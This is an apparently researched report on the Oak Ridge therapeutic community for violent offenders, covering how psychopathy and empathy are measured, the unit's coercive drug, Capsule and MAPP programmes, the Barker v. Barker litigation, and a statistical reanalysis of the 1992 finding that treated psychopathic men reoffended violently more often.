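# Did empathy-building therapy make psychopathic offenders more violent, and what does it imply for training AI?

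## Psychopathy, two kinds of empathy, and how reoffending is counted

From the mid-1960s the staff of Oak Ridge, a maximum-security hospital in Ontario, Canada, ran an intensive therapy programme that aimed to teach offenders empathy and honest communication. In 1992 Rice, Harris and Cormier published an evaluation suggesting that the programme had backfired for psychopathic men. Those who had gone through it were violent again more often than similar men who had not, while treated patients who were not psychopathic did better than their untreated counterparts.

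How much weight to give that depends on what "psychopathic" meant in the study, what kind of empathy therapy might build, and how researchers find out whether a released man has been violent again.

### What a checklist score measures

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits, including callousness, deceitfulness, shallow emotion and a lack of remorse, usually together with persistent antisocial behaviour. It has no entry in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. The nearest entry is antisocial personality disorder, which is easily confused with psychopathy. But a person can qualify for antisocial personality disorder without the lack of empathy or the superficial charm typical of psychopathy (Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata, *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, 2025). Up to 90% of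 offenders qualify for antisocial personality disorder, while 30% or fewer qualify as psychopathic (Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey, *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, 2002). Most of the older treatment studies looked at the broader group with antisocial personality disorder, so they provide little evidence about psychopathic patients in particular.

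Researchers usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater interviews the person, reads his institutional file and scores 20 items as 0 if the trait is absent, 1 if it is partly present, or 2 if it is present and stable. The total runs from 0 to 40. Eight items make up Factor 1, which covers manipulative and callous traits such as grandiosity, lying and lack of remorse. Ten make up Factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial conduct, including irresponsibility and delinquency in adolescence. The other two items, promiscuity and many short marital relationships, belong to neither factor.

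By convention, a diagnosis starts between 25 and 30 points. Larsen (2019), in *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research*, stresses that this is not a strict threshold, since most researchers treat psychopathy as a matter of degree. But comparing psychopathic patients with others requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off changes who is in the group. A man with full marks on Factor 2 and on the two items that belong to neither factor has 24 points, so he would need one point from Factor 1 to count as psychopathic at a cut-off of 25, and six at a cut-off of 30. Such men are presumably rare. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, scored 804 men in American prisons, and the 178 who reached 30 averaged about 12 of the 16 points on Factor 1 and 17 of the 20 on Factor 2. Another 337 men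 scored between 20 and 30, and some of them would count as psychopathic in one study and not in another.

A high PCL-R score also doesn't explain why a patient is the way he is. Larsen grants that two raters tend to give the same man a similar score, so the checklist is good at picking out a recognisable class of patients. But Larsen compares the score to a blood-sugar reading, which is only a proxy for diabetes, and a person with an odd reading who doesn't have the disease will respond quite differently to insulin. The score can predict violence without explaining it, much as an insurer can set prices by a driver's age and address without a theory of why some drivers crash. Many researchers now suspect that high scorers fall into several subtypes with different causes. So if treated men with high scores do worse as a group than untreated ones, it doesn't follow that the therapy went wrong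 because of a defect they all share.

Brain imaging has not settled the matter. In a later essay, *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, Larsen reports that he and three colleagues catalogued 791 results from 38 structural MRI studies and found that 64% were null, meaning not statistically significant. Review articles covering the same period reported only about 9% nulls on average, which made the evidence look much stronger. About a third of the catalogued results were positive, which is still more than chance would produce, though Larsen adds that the positive ones often point in opposite directions. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), which Larsen co-authored, also found mostly nulls for a region behind the forehead that often features in theories of psychopathy. Radecki and colleagues did find a larger cortical surface area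 in their high-scoring men, and they could partly predict Factor 1 scores from the cortex alone in men whose data they had held back. Even if that result holds up, scans of grown men in prison can't show whether the brain difference came first.

### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy is responding to another person's feelings with feelings of one's own. Suppose a woman tells her brother that her medical tests went fine, but he works out from her flat voice that she is frightened. He is using cognitive empathy. If his stomach then tightens and he wants to sit down with her, he is also feeling affective empathy. A different brother might read her just as accurately, feel nothing, and decide that this is a good time to ask her for money.

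Researchers define and divide empathy in different ways. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites a count of 43 distinct definitions. Radecki and colleagues treat concern for another's welfare as a third category, while much of the field counts it as affective empathy.

The second brother is roughly the popular picture of a psychopath. According to *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, a common theory holds that psychopathic people lack affective empathy but have normal cognitive empathy, which would explain how they can charm and manipulate people whose feelings don't move them. The evidence fits this only loosely. In *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, Campos, Pasion and colleagues pooled 477 records covering 142,692 people. Samples higher in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower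 on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. The average person in those samples would stand at about the 34th percentile of the comparison group for affective empathy and the 41st for cognitive. Both gaps are modest, and the groups overlap a great deal. Groups selected for antisocial behaviour showed the reverse pattern, with a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (0.43) and hardly any in affective (0.11).

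Radecki and colleagues found something similar in prisons. Men with high Factor 1 scores reported less concern for others, and men with high Factor 2 scores reported taking other people's point of view less often. These were questionnaires, though, and the PCL-R partly measures a readiness to lie. Performance tests give mixed results. The meta-analysis *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* links psychopathic traits to worse performance on tasks of reading other minds. The link is stronger for the manipulative and callous traits than for the impulsive ones, the opposite of what one would expect from Radecki and colleagues' questionnaires. But in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, where inmates had to read emotions from photographs of eyes, PCL-R scores had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.09 for the total score and 0.02 for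 Factor 1).

Psychopathic people may not have an empathy deficit at all. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review in which Larsen and three co-authors gathered 66 studies of people scored on Hare's checklists. Of 1,672 reported results, 89% were null. Small studies often miss small effects, and these averaged fewer than 90 people each, but 11% positive results is still fewer than one would expect from Campos and colleagues' estimates. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, would detect a gap of 0.40 a little under half the time and a gap of 0.22 perhaps one time in six. The better-powered studies also had more nulls than the weaker ones, when a real effect should produce fewer.

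The same review points out that lack of empathy is one of the PCL-R's own items, so a rater who thinks a man is unfeeling gives him a higher score. If high scorers then do as well as anyone else on an empathy test, the test may be poor or the rater's impression may have been wrong. The review also questions the validity of several of the tests, including the one that uses photographs of eyes.

Psychopathic people probably have a modest average deficit in affective empathy and plausibly a smaller one in cognitive empathy. Neither deficit is established firmly enough for anyone to infer from a PCL-R score what a particular man can feel. None of these results shows that psychopathic people are better than average at reading others.

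### Counting new offences

Recidivism is a return to offending after release. General recidivism counts any new offence, including theft, while violent recidivism counts only violent offences. At Oak Ridge, about the same proportion of treated and untreated psychopathic men reoffended overall, but more of the treated men reoffended violently.

Researchers almost never observe the offences themselves. They use police, court or hospital records, which include an assault only if somebody reports it, the police find the right man and an official writes it down. Much violence, especially at home, presumably goes unrecorded, so recorded rates understate the true ones. If the records miss the same share of violence in two groups, the more violent group will still have the higher recorded rate. But the comparison can mislead when the authorities watch one group more closely. A man under supervision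 after leaving a hospital has more people around him who will notice and record an assault than a man who has finished his sentence and is unsupervised.

Reoffending rates also depend on the length of follow-up. Someone who attacks a stranger three years after release counts as a success in a two-year study but a failure in a ten-year one. The follow-ups that Skeem and colleagues review differ by about that much. They lasted two years for men in seven English prisons, an average of ten years at Oak Ridge, and anywhere from zero to six years for imprisoned sex offenders in Kingston, Ontario. Raw percentages from different studies are therefore a poor basis for comparison.

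Even within one study, you can't judge a treatment from the reoffending rate of treated patients alone. If 60% of psychopathic men reoffend after therapy, the rate without it might have been 80% or 40%. Skeem and colleagues describe a therapeutic community in Saskatoon whose former patients Hemphill and Wong followed up in 1992. Psychopathic patients were reconvicted more often than the others, but there was no untreated group, and they might well have done worse whatever happened to them in hospital. How much more often psychopathic offenders reoffend is disputed, as the umbrella review *Psychopathy and dangerousness* shows, which is another reason to measure the untreated rate instead of assuming it.

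The choice of comparison group can also mislead. Gretton and colleagues followed 220 adolescent sex offenders for an average of ten years. Among high scorers on the youth version of the checklist, 30% of those who completed treatment were violent again, compared with 80% of those who did not. Some or all of that gap could come from who stayed rather than from the treatment, because, as Skeem and colleagues caution, psychopathic patients who drop out may be more likely to reoffend anyway.

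Assigning people to treatment at random would deal with this, but nobody did so at Oak Ridge. The next best option is a matched comparison group, made up of untreated people whom the researchers choose because they resemble the treated ones on specific characteristics. Rice, Harris and Cormier matched on age, criminal history and the offence that had led to confinement. Matching accounts for those characteristics, but the groups can still differ in others, such as whatever sent one man to a hospital and another to prison.

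The Oak Ridge result is even harder to establish, because it is a claim of moderation, meaning that a treatment affects different kinds of people differently. Supporting it requires four groups, psychopathic and non-psychopathic men, each both treated and untreated, and dividing the sample four ways leaves some groups small. When Skeem and colleagues surveyed the field in 2002, they found only two controlled studies of whether psychopathy changes the effect of treatment on reoffending. Neither was randomised, and one of them was the Oak Ridge evaluation.

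### Why clinicians expected failure and tried anyway

Clinicians believed psychopathy was untreatable long before either study. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, noticed that his psychopathic patients, unlike his others, saw nothing wrong with their own attitudes or behaviour. He took this as a strong sign that treatment would be futile, though according to Larsen the book ends with slight hope for future methods. In 1946 the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman called the typical psychopath "a virtually incurable case". Larsen finds the same belief in a 1978 review by Suedfeld and Landon. Hare wrote in *Without Conscience* (1993) that the chapter on treatment should be the shortest in any book on psychopathy, a remark he said many writers had made before him.

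There is a reasonable argument for pessimism about treating psychopathy. The success of psychotherapy depends a good deal on the bond between patient and therapist, and on the patient's willingness to be open and to examine himself. Someone who lies fluently, feels little and blames others for his troubles is badly placed on all three counts. But the pessimists had little evidence beyond their own clinical experience. Few of the early studies had a control group, and many grouped psychopathic patients with everyone else who had a long criminal record.

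This may help explain why some hospitals tried therapeutic communities, in which patients live together, run much of daily life and treat one another through group discussion. In theory, this avoids Cleckley's obstacle. A man who sees nothing wrong with himself has little reason to confide in a doctor, and may fool the doctor, but he should find it harder to fool people who live with him all day, some of whom know the same tricks. Skeem and colleagues write that the Oak Ridge community was supposed to give mentally disordered offenders a sense of empathy and of responsibility for each other. The Saskatoon community, which opened in 1980, also relied on the good influence of peers.

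Oak Ridge was also not a programme specifically for psychopaths. The PCL-R came out only in 1991, and the evaluators used old hospital files to score the former patients and their untreated counterparts. The average score was 19, well below any usual cut-off. The patients at Oak Ridge largely ran the community themselves, whereas professional staff supervised the one in Saskatoon.

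## What the Oak Ridge programme did

Oak Ridge was the maximum-security division of a provincial mental hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. Until the 1960s it mostly confined people, many for life. Its doctors relied on sedatives, tranquillisers, electroshock and sometimes brain surgery, chiefly to make patients easier to manage. The psychiatrist Barry Boyd, who took charge in 1960, wanted to treat the patients and eventually release some of them, and in 1965 he hired another psychiatrist, Elliott Barker, to work out how. Both men knew they would never have enough therapists, so they decided that the patients would have to treat one another, in what became the Social Therapy Unit.

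Most of what follows comes from *Barker v. Barker* (Morgan, 2020), an Ontario judge's ruling on a lawsuit by 28 former patients. Justice Morgan found against the doctors, and the plaintiffs who testified had money at stake and were recalling events up to fifty years old. But his account of the unit's design relies on articles that Barker and his successor, Gary Maier, published, so some of the harshest details are among the least disputed.

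### Buber, Jones and the use of force

Barker took the idea of the therapeutic community from the British psychiatrist Maxwell Jones, who had developed one at the Henderson Hospital in the late 1940s. Jones's patients made decisions together, which was supposed to improve how they communicated and so help them take responsibility for what they did. Barker combined this with Martin Buber's philosophy of dialogue, in which two people address each other without pretence. He reasoned that violent patients' experiences had left them unable to talk honestly with anyone, and that their violence would fade if a community taught them how. Just before he started at Oak Ridge, he visited Buber in Israel and then went to China to study how prison camps there tried to reform character.

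In 1968 Barker set out the theory in an article called "Buber Behind Bars". His co-author was Mike Mason, a patient who had been sent to Oak Ridge after killing his girlfriend. They listed five principles:

1. Mental illness is basically a breakdown in communication between people.
2. What helps a sick person most is a direct encounter, in which each person turns to the other and speaks without pretence.
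3. The patient is the main agent of therapy. In some ways he is better at it than a professional, whose job is to make room for the encounter.
4. Everything that happens in the institution should serve the treatment.
5. Force is legitimate in treating illnesses that patients don't recognise, in places where they will stay locked up until they change.

The fifth principle is Barker's answer to a problem Cleckley raised, that the patient sees nothing wrong with himself. Such a man won't volunteer for treatment, so Barker thought it had to be compulsory. But the fifth principle fits badly with the second, because a man who stays locked up until he changes "in a recognizable way", as Barker put it, has a strong reason to pretend he has changed.

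Cayley gives a more sympathetic account of Barker's thinking in *The Strange Case of Oak Ridge and the Question of Historical Memory*. Cayley is a broadcaster who interviewed Barker in the 1980s and became his friend. In his telling, Barker believed that vicious treatment had robbed psychopaths of their conscience, at least for a time, so that nobody could appeal to it. The therapy was supposed to find that conscience and wake it up, and Barker thought this required first breaking down the patient's defences, by coercion if necessary.

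### Patients as therapists

The psychiatrists worked business hours. Douglas Tate, a psychologist who directed the unit in 1976 and 1977, testified that there were three nurses for 150 patients. The other staff were attendants, whom Morgan describes as effectively security guards, and no professional supervised them. Barker and Mason wrote that staff were "by decree" not expected to discuss patients' thoughts and feelings with them, since the patients were responsible for therapy. The arrangement began because money was short, but Barker came to see it as an advantage, because a man living among his therapists was in therapy all day instead of for an hour a week.

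Experienced patients, whom the unit called "teachers", watched over and instructed the others. Under cross-examination, Tate agreed that "nine times out of ten" these teachers would be psychopaths, and that the programmes ran for the most part "totally unsupervised by professional staff". This was an estimate made four decades later, not a count from the files. "Psychopath" was a loose diagnosis at Oak Ridge. The English psychiatrist John Gunn, who visited in about 1970, asked what one young "psychopath" had done and learned that he had repeatedly stolen money from his mother. The former patients' average PCL-R score was so low that many of the teachers might not have met a modern cut-off. Even so, Tate's answer implies that men whom the staff considered psychopathic did most of the teaching.

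Patients also ran the unit's committees. If a man broke a rule or upset the ward, a Clarification Committee investigated and wrote a report. If the Treatment Committee decided that the behaviour was a symptom of his illness, it could recommend therapy, including specific drugs. If the Sanction Committee decided that he had done it on purpose, it could recommend a punishment. Both kinds of recommendation went to a committee of staff and patients for approval. Until then, only patients had a say. The Treatment Committee also proposed changes in other men's medication, paired men up for therapy and advised on who should be in restraints. According to Tate, the patients could put a man in restraints and decide how long he stayed in them.

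The usual restraint was a strap, like a seat belt, that joined one man's wrist to another's. Barker saw this as therapy too, because a dangerous man could stay in company instead of sitting in a cell, and the man strapped to him would get the satisfaction of being useful. Barker wrote that the committees made "tactical use of the patient's enemies and friends" when choosing partners, who might spend sixteen hours a day together. The idea was that even an enemy would learn to care for the man he was tied to.

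One plaintiff, who had come to the unit as a small boy of 14, testified that he spent several days strapped to a man convicted of murder and of sexual offences against children. Stephen Hucker, a psychiatrist who testified for the defence, conceded that this could have harmed the boy for life. Other plaintiffs said that fellow patients had them confined for making sarcastic remarks, losing track of a group discussion or challenging a teacher, and Morgan found that their medical records tended to confirm this.

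Tate defended compulsory treatment by arguing that if patients could choose their own hospital or ward, "manipulative psychopaths" would end up controlling the terms of their own detention. That was a fair worry, but the committee system gave some of these men a good deal of control over how other patients were detained.

### Drugs to break down defences

Barker called the drug programme Defence Disruptive Therapy. Patients took amphetamines, the sedative Amytal, an antidepressant, alcohol or scopolamine, which causes delirium, alone or in combination. The drugs were supposed to weaken the defences that kept a man from being honest, and he was strapped at the wrist to a fellow patient he could be honest with. Barker noted that using patients as observers also made the treatment affordable.

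In his own article on the therapy, Barker wrote that patients then hardly slept or ate. Their hearts raced, some vomited, and they hallucinated, became paranoid and lost touch with reality. Later they remembered the episode only in patches. Barker thought the useful part came in the weeks afterwards, when patients seemed "less well defended, more sensitive, restless and troubled". Their anxiety could last for two months. He also suspected that a longer and more complete delirium produced stronger after-effects, which he considered an advantage.

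John Bradford, a psychiatrist who testified for the plaintiffs, described similar effects but drew the opposite conclusion. He said that the amphetamines could cause paranoid psychosis, which he called the kind most likely to lead to violence, and that in patients with schizophrenia each psychotic episode makes recovery harder. Hucker agreed under cross-examination that the drugs could cause homicidal or suicidal thoughts, and that Barker had written about using the wrist straps to control that risk.

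Morgan's main complaint about the design is that the doctors gave a lot of thought to breaking men down but almost none to rebuilding them. Cayley replies that this misunderstands the theory, because Barker never thought a psychiatrist could rebuild another person and expected the men to heal by opening up to one another once their defences broke down. If Cayley is right, a patient's recovery depended almost entirely on the men around him, most of whom were untrained and some of whom were dangerous.

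The programme also used LSD from 1967. A patient usually took it with a partner and discussed the experience with him afterwards. Maier, who ran the unit after Barker, later put patients into groups of four, who prepared together and took the drug in turn. He generally injected it himself and often stayed for part of the session, so LSD sessions had the closest staff supervision in the programme. He hoped patients would come to know themselves. To prepare them, he assigned the *Tibetan Book of the Dead*, the *Tao Te Ching* and the writings of Timothy Leary, but no medical literature. One plaintiff recalled Maier announcing to the ward that he held the cure for psychopathy in the palm of his hand.

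Barker had proposed a controlled study of LSD, but in August 1975 the hospital's clinical committee recorded in its minutes that "valid research is not being carried out on LSD". That same year Maier gave the drug to 26 men at once, and the attendants, who had to keep order among them, rebelled. Boyd asked Maier not to commit the hospital to further sessions until the matter was resolved. When Tate and Maier later submitted a paper on the LSD work to a journal, a reviewer pointed out that they should have measured the patients' aggression before and after if it mattered to the programme.

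### The Total Encounter Capsule

The Capsule was a soundproof, windowless room, about eight feet by ten, with a toilet in the open, no furniture and a light that never went off. Groups of patients lived in it naked for up to eleven days. They took liquid food through straws in the wall while other patients watched them through a one-way mirror and on closed-circuit television. Many were on the defence-disrupting drugs at the time, and some were strapped together.

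The Capsule was the closest Barker came to Buber's encounter. A man in it had only a few others to deal with and could never get more than a few feet away from them. Barker often paired patients with schizophrenia, whose emotions he thought were chaotic, with psychopaths, who he thought had none, so that each would have to confront his opposite. He borrowed the nudity from a Californian psychologist who thought uncovering the body might help uncover the mind. He also worried that patients might use clothing as a weapon.

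Barker reported that 90% of participants found the Capsule helpful and 10% found it of no particular value. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the men were answering people who had a large say in whether they would ever be released. Plaintiffs testified that the closeness and nudity were worst for the young and the submissive, who might share the room with older sex offenders. The defence's experts disagreed. Jonathan Freedman compared the nudity to a locker room. Graham Turrall agreed that forced nudity would degrade anyone, but said it was intended to, because this weakened a patient's defences. Thomas Gutheil, a Harvard psychiatrist, said he had never heard of any secure hospital using anything like it, before or since.

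### MAPP, the disciplinary programme

The Motivation, Attitude, Participation Program, or MAPP, was for patients who disrupted the others. Barker described it as education rather than punishment, taught by someone who had probably been a troublemaker himself and knew all the tricks. It was supposed to make patients want to take part, and therefore want to get better.

It began with three or four days alone in a bare cell, where the man wore only a heavy gown. He then joined a group that sat on a stone floor, legs straight out and fingers interlaced, for sessions of about four hours. He could move only four times in a session, and only with the teacher's permission. To get out he needed fourteen perfect days in a row, and a slip of the tongue or an unauthorised movement counted as a failure. A milder version required ten days. He could earn back his clothes, or earn a cushion, along the way.

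Butler, Long and Rower, who studied the unit for Ontario's Ombudsman in 1977, found that it was easy to send a man to MAPP and hard for him to leave. He could be sent there for hitting somebody, but also for suicidal behaviour or not talking enough. They called MAPP "mental torment". The plaintiffs all said it was the harshest of the programmes. Bradford called the enforced stillness "positional torture", and Gutheil, testifying for the defence, accepted that MAPP was a harsh sanction designed to cause psychological distress. Maier denied there was any discomfort, and said he had never heard of a patient who couldn't eventually get the teacher's attention and shift position.

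### When it ended

The published end dates differ by five years. The Waypoint Centre for Mental Health Care, the hospital's successor, says in its *History of Research at Waypoint* that the unit officially closed in 1978. Harris and Rice, two of the three researchers who later evaluated the programme, also date the collapse to 1978 in *Psychopathy Research at Oak Ridge*, and blame a power struggle between the clinical leaders and the security-minded nursing staff. Morgan, however, writes that Julia O'Reilly directed the unit from 1978 until a wholesale restructuring in 1983.

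Both dates make sense if 1978 marks the end of the therapeutic community as Barker and Maier had conceived it, and 1983 the end of the unit. The disciplinary side continued after 1978. According to medical notes, one plaintiff was in MAPP and then in its milder version in the spring of 1979, and staff were still sending another man to MAPP after that. So a patient in 1970 and a patient in 1980 went through rather different programmes, though both were in the Social Therapy Unit.

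### Early praise

For most of its life the unit had an excellent reputation. Cayley lists admiring coverage in the *Globe and Mail* and on CBC radio, and an endorsement from a parliamentary committee that visited. Thornton and Blud, in *The Influence of Psychopathic Traits on Response to Treatment*, quote a Canadian government report on Oak Ridge: "Here psychopaths are treated with success." Butler, Long and Rower were alarmed by MAPP but thought the unit as a whole had "the hallmark of being right".

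None of this praise rested on a sound comparison of treated and untreated patients, and Harris and Rice write that nobody had properly evaluated the programme. The success stories are about individual patients. Mason left Oak Ridge in 1968 and became a family lawyer. Matt Lamb, who had killed two strangers in 1966, spent seven years in the unit and then a year living with Barker's family, where he sometimes looked after their small daughter. He later joined the Rhodesian army and died in 1976. These two cases, picked by a friend of Barker's, don't show how the other patients fared. They are better evidence of how strongly Barker believed in the treatment, since he let Lamb live with his family.

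### The lawsuit

The case began in 2000 as a proposed class action against Barker, Maier and the province. In 2003 a judge refused to let it proceed as a class action because each man's history was different, and 28 former patients continued with individual claims. In 2017 they won a summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial. In *Barker v. Barker* (2018), the Ontario Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and sent the case to trial. By then Barker was too ill to testify.

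The plaintiffs argued that the doctors had breached their fiduciary duty to act in patients' best interests and had committed assault and battery. Much of the argument was about consent. The province produced signed forms for the drug and Capsule sessions, and said patients had watched others undergo the same treatments and discussed them at length. Maier testified that a man could drop out of the LSD preparation without penalty. But Maier had also called the programmes the "principal door to freedom", and conceded that men who stayed out of them could expect to spend a decade or more in maximum security. According to minutes from 1977, Tate told colleagues that patients had asked to leave treatment and that staff had refused.

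The defence had a case for the programme. Hucker had described it in 2003 as "a pioneering effort to provide treatment to these otherwise untreatable patients". Vernon Quinsey, the hospital's first director of research, said that the doctors had weighed risks and benefits in the spirit of the 1960s, when many people thought LSD led to self-discovery. He also said that the drug sessions were popular with patients. Cayley adds that the alternative was to tranquillise these men and forget them, that many of the plaintiffs had done terrible things, and that Morgan applied the standards of 2020 to the 1960s.

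I think Cayley is right about the doctors' motives and mostly wrong about the standards. Gutheil, the defence's own expert, agreed that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s clearly understood that they needed informed consent and had to let subjects withdraw. The hospital's clinical committee and the journal reviewers also raised objections in the 1970s. Hucker's support was also qualified. He called the programme "experimental" in a 2002 draft but denied this in the version filed the next year, and at trial he said he and Gunn had been horrified by it.

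Morgan ruled for all 28 plaintiffs in June 2020. He decided that the programmes had been both bad treatment and bad research. He found that 18 of the men had suffered some long-term harm, substantial in three cases, and the other ten only short-term harm. These men chose to sue, so the proportions are weak evidence about the unit's patients in general. The awards ranged from $1,000 to $2.7 million, according to *Court of Appeal decision 'monumental victory' for psychiatric patients* (McKiernan, 2022).

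The province and the doctors appealed, and in July 2022 the Court of Appeal upheld most of the result on narrower grounds. According to the law firm Blaney McMurtry's *Court of Appeal Summaries* (2022), the court upheld the finding that the doctors and the province had breached their fiduciary duty to every man except one, who had never been in any of the three programmes. It upheld the finding of battery only for nine men to whom the doctors had given drugs directly, because battery requires direct contact and patients had done most of the other acts. It reversed the finding of assault for everyone, since a general fear of being sent to MAPP is not a fear of imminent harm. It left punitive damages in place for 14 men.

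The appeal judges also corrected Morgan's finding that the drug treatment had turned one plaintiff into a rapist and mass murderer after his release in 1972. They called it a clear error because the man had committed dangerous sexual crimes before he came to Oak Ridge.

Ontario and the doctors then asked to appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada. The court refused on 30 March 2023, according to its docket for *His Majesty the King in Right of Ontario v. Reginald Barker*, so the 2022 ruling stood.

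## The 1992 evaluation and its numbers

Rice and Harris started working together at Oak Ridge after the therapeutic community had fallen apart. They complained that the hospital had abolished a world-famous programme before anyone had learned whether it worked. Its clinicians had been especially hopeful about psychopaths, so Rice and Harris also spent a lot of time on whether psychopathy existed and how to measure it. In 1985 they asked the Ontario Mental Health Foundation to fund an evaluation, with a separate analysis of the psychopathic patients. They planned to use Hare's checklist, which was so new that they worked from a mimeographed manual sent from Vancouver.

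Rice and Harris decided to analyse psychopathic patients separately before they had any results, because the programme's leaders expected those patients to benefit. This makes a chance finding less likely, since researchers who divide a sample in every way they can think of will usually find some subgroup that a treatment seems to harm, by luck alone. Rice and Harris also worked for the hospital they were evaluating, which presumably biased them towards finding that the programme worked, if it biased them at all.

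### Who they compared with whom

*Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (Rice, Harris and Cormier, 1992) was a retrospective study based on old records. Its treated group was 176 men who had spent at least two years in the therapeutic community while it was most active. According to Reidy, Kearns and DeGue, in *Reducing psychopathic violence*, that period was 1968 to 1978, and the men might have had up to 80 hours of group therapy a week.

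The untreated men had also been to Oak Ridge, but only for an assessment, and almost all of them were then convicted and went to prison. They are a better comparison than ordinary prisoners because somebody had suspected a mental disorder in them too. For each treated man, the researchers looked for an untreated man of similar age, criminal history and index offence (the offence that brought a man to Oak Ridge). They picked these characteristics because these predict reoffending most consistently. They also tried to match men whose offences were from around the same time. Larsen counts 146 untreated men, so if the matching was one to one, 30 of the treated men had no counterpart.

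The researchers then scored the men on the PCL-R from their hospital files, without interviews. They used police and hospital records to find out what the men had done after release, over an average of about ten and a half years. The people who did the tracing didn't know the men's PCL-R scores, so a high score couldn't make them quicker to read an ambiguous scuffle as an assault.

By Larsen's count, 92 of the men were psychopathic, somewhat more than a quarter of the sample. The average score was 19, and PCL-R scores in a group like this typically have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so only about one man in twelve would reach 30. The cut-off must therefore have been near the bottom of the conventional range of 25 to 30, and many of the men classed as psychopathic would not have met a cut-off of 30.

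### The results

Skeem and colleagues give the reoffending rates for all four groups:

| | Treated | Untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent recidivism, psychopathic men | 77% | 55% | +22 points |
| Violent recidivism, other men | 22% | 39% | −17 points |
| General recidivism, psychopathic men | 87% | 90% | −3 points |
| General recidivism, other men | 44% | 58% | −14 points |

Reidy and colleagues give 45% instead of 39% for the untreated men who were not psychopathic. If they are right, the programme looks better for non-psychopathic men, and the contrast with psychopathic men is larger.

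The general recidivism figures limit what the programme can have done to the psychopathic men. It didn't turn law-abiding men into criminals, because nine in ten of the untreated psychopathic men reoffended anyway. The difference is in the kind of offence. Among the psychopathic men who reoffended at all, about 89% of the treated ones committed a violent offence, compared with about 61% of the untreated ones. (These two figures come from dividing the violent rate by the general rate.)

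Rice and colleagues drew an almost hopeful lesson from this. Most clinicians doubted that anything could change a psychopath, so the researchers thought it remarkable that the programme had changed these men's rate of violence, even though the change was for the worse.

### How many men the gap represents

The calculations below are this report's, not Rice and colleagues'. They use the published percentages and Larsen's statement that 46 of the 92 psychopathic men had been treated, which leaves 46 untreated.

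In a group of 46, 77% is about 35 men and 55% is about 25, so the most famous result in research on treating psychopathy is a difference of about ten men.

The usual way to compare two such groups is an odds ratio. A group's odds of violence are the number of men who were violent divided by the number who were not. The odds were 35 to 11, or about 3.2, for the treated men and 25 to 21, or about 1.2, for the untreated men. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.7, where 1 would mean no difference.

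To estimate how much chance could have affected this odds ratio, we take its logarithm, about 0.98, and estimate the standard error of that logarithm as the square root of 1/35 + 1/11 + 1/25 + 1/21, about 0.46. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 6.5. The data are therefore compatible with a programme that barely changed psychopathic men's odds of violence and with one that multiplied them by six.

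Larsen's 46 can't be quite right, though. If 35 men out of 46 were violent, the rate would be 76%, and if 36 were, it would be 78%. No number of men gives 77%, and none gives 55% either. A split of 52 treated and 40 untreated men also adds up to 92, and it fits all four percentages for psychopathic men:

- **Violent recidivism:** 40 of 52 treated men (77%) and 22 of 40 untreated men (55%).
- **General recidivism:** 45 of 52 treated men (87%) and 36 of 40 untreated men (90%).

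This is the most even split that fits, though a few more lopsided ones also do. The choice makes very little difference, since the odds ratio is still 2.7 and the interval becomes 1.1 to 6.7.

With either split, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3 times in 100 if the programme had no effect on psychopathic men. That is just below the conventional threshold of 5 in 100. If two fewer treated men had reoffended violently, the result would have missed the threshold.

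The true odds ratio is also more likely to be below 2.7 than above it. With groups of this size, an odds ratio must be at least about 2.4 to be statistically significant. If the programme really raised the odds of violence by half, a study this small could have reached significance only if its sample happened to exaggerate the harm. Researchers are more likely to publish and cite significant results than null ones, so small studies that become famous tend to overstate their effects.

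### Why the opposite results matter more than either gap

Among the men who were not psychopathic, those who had been treated did better. If Larsen's totals and the 52–40 split are both right, this group had 124 treated and 106 untreated men. About 27 of the treated men and 41 of the untreated men were violent again, which gives an odds ratio of 0.44, with an interval of about 0.25 to 0.79.

Treatment was associated with 2.7 times the odds of violence among psychopathic men and 0.44 times the odds among the other men. The ratio between these figures is about 6, with an interval of roughly 2 to 18. If the programme had the same effect on everyone, a contrast this strong would appear by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The evidence that the two groups fared differently under treatment is much stronger than the evidence that treatment harmed psychopathic men.

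The contrast is also less vulnerable to some kinds of bias, such as differences in detection. If former patients were supervised more closely than former prisoners, the records may include a larger share of their violence. Hospital records were one of the two sources, and a man who had lived at Oak Ridge for years was presumably more likely to return to a hospital after an assault.

Suppose this made a former patient's violence 1.4 times as likely to end up in the records. That would raise a 55% rate to 77%, which would account for all of the apparent harm. But the same bias would apply to the treated men who were not psychopathic. Correcting for it would lower their recorded rate from 22% to about 16%, compared with 39% for untreated men who were not psychopathic. The programme would then look harmless for psychopathic men and extremely good for everyone else, so the two groups would still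 have responded differently.

A bias could produce the whole pattern only if it worked in opposite directions in the two groups, or at least much more strongly in one of them. That is possible, because staff might have supervised men they thought of as psychopaths more closely than others. They couldn't have known the men's PCL-R scores, which the researchers hadn't worked out yet, but they had their own loose diagnoses.

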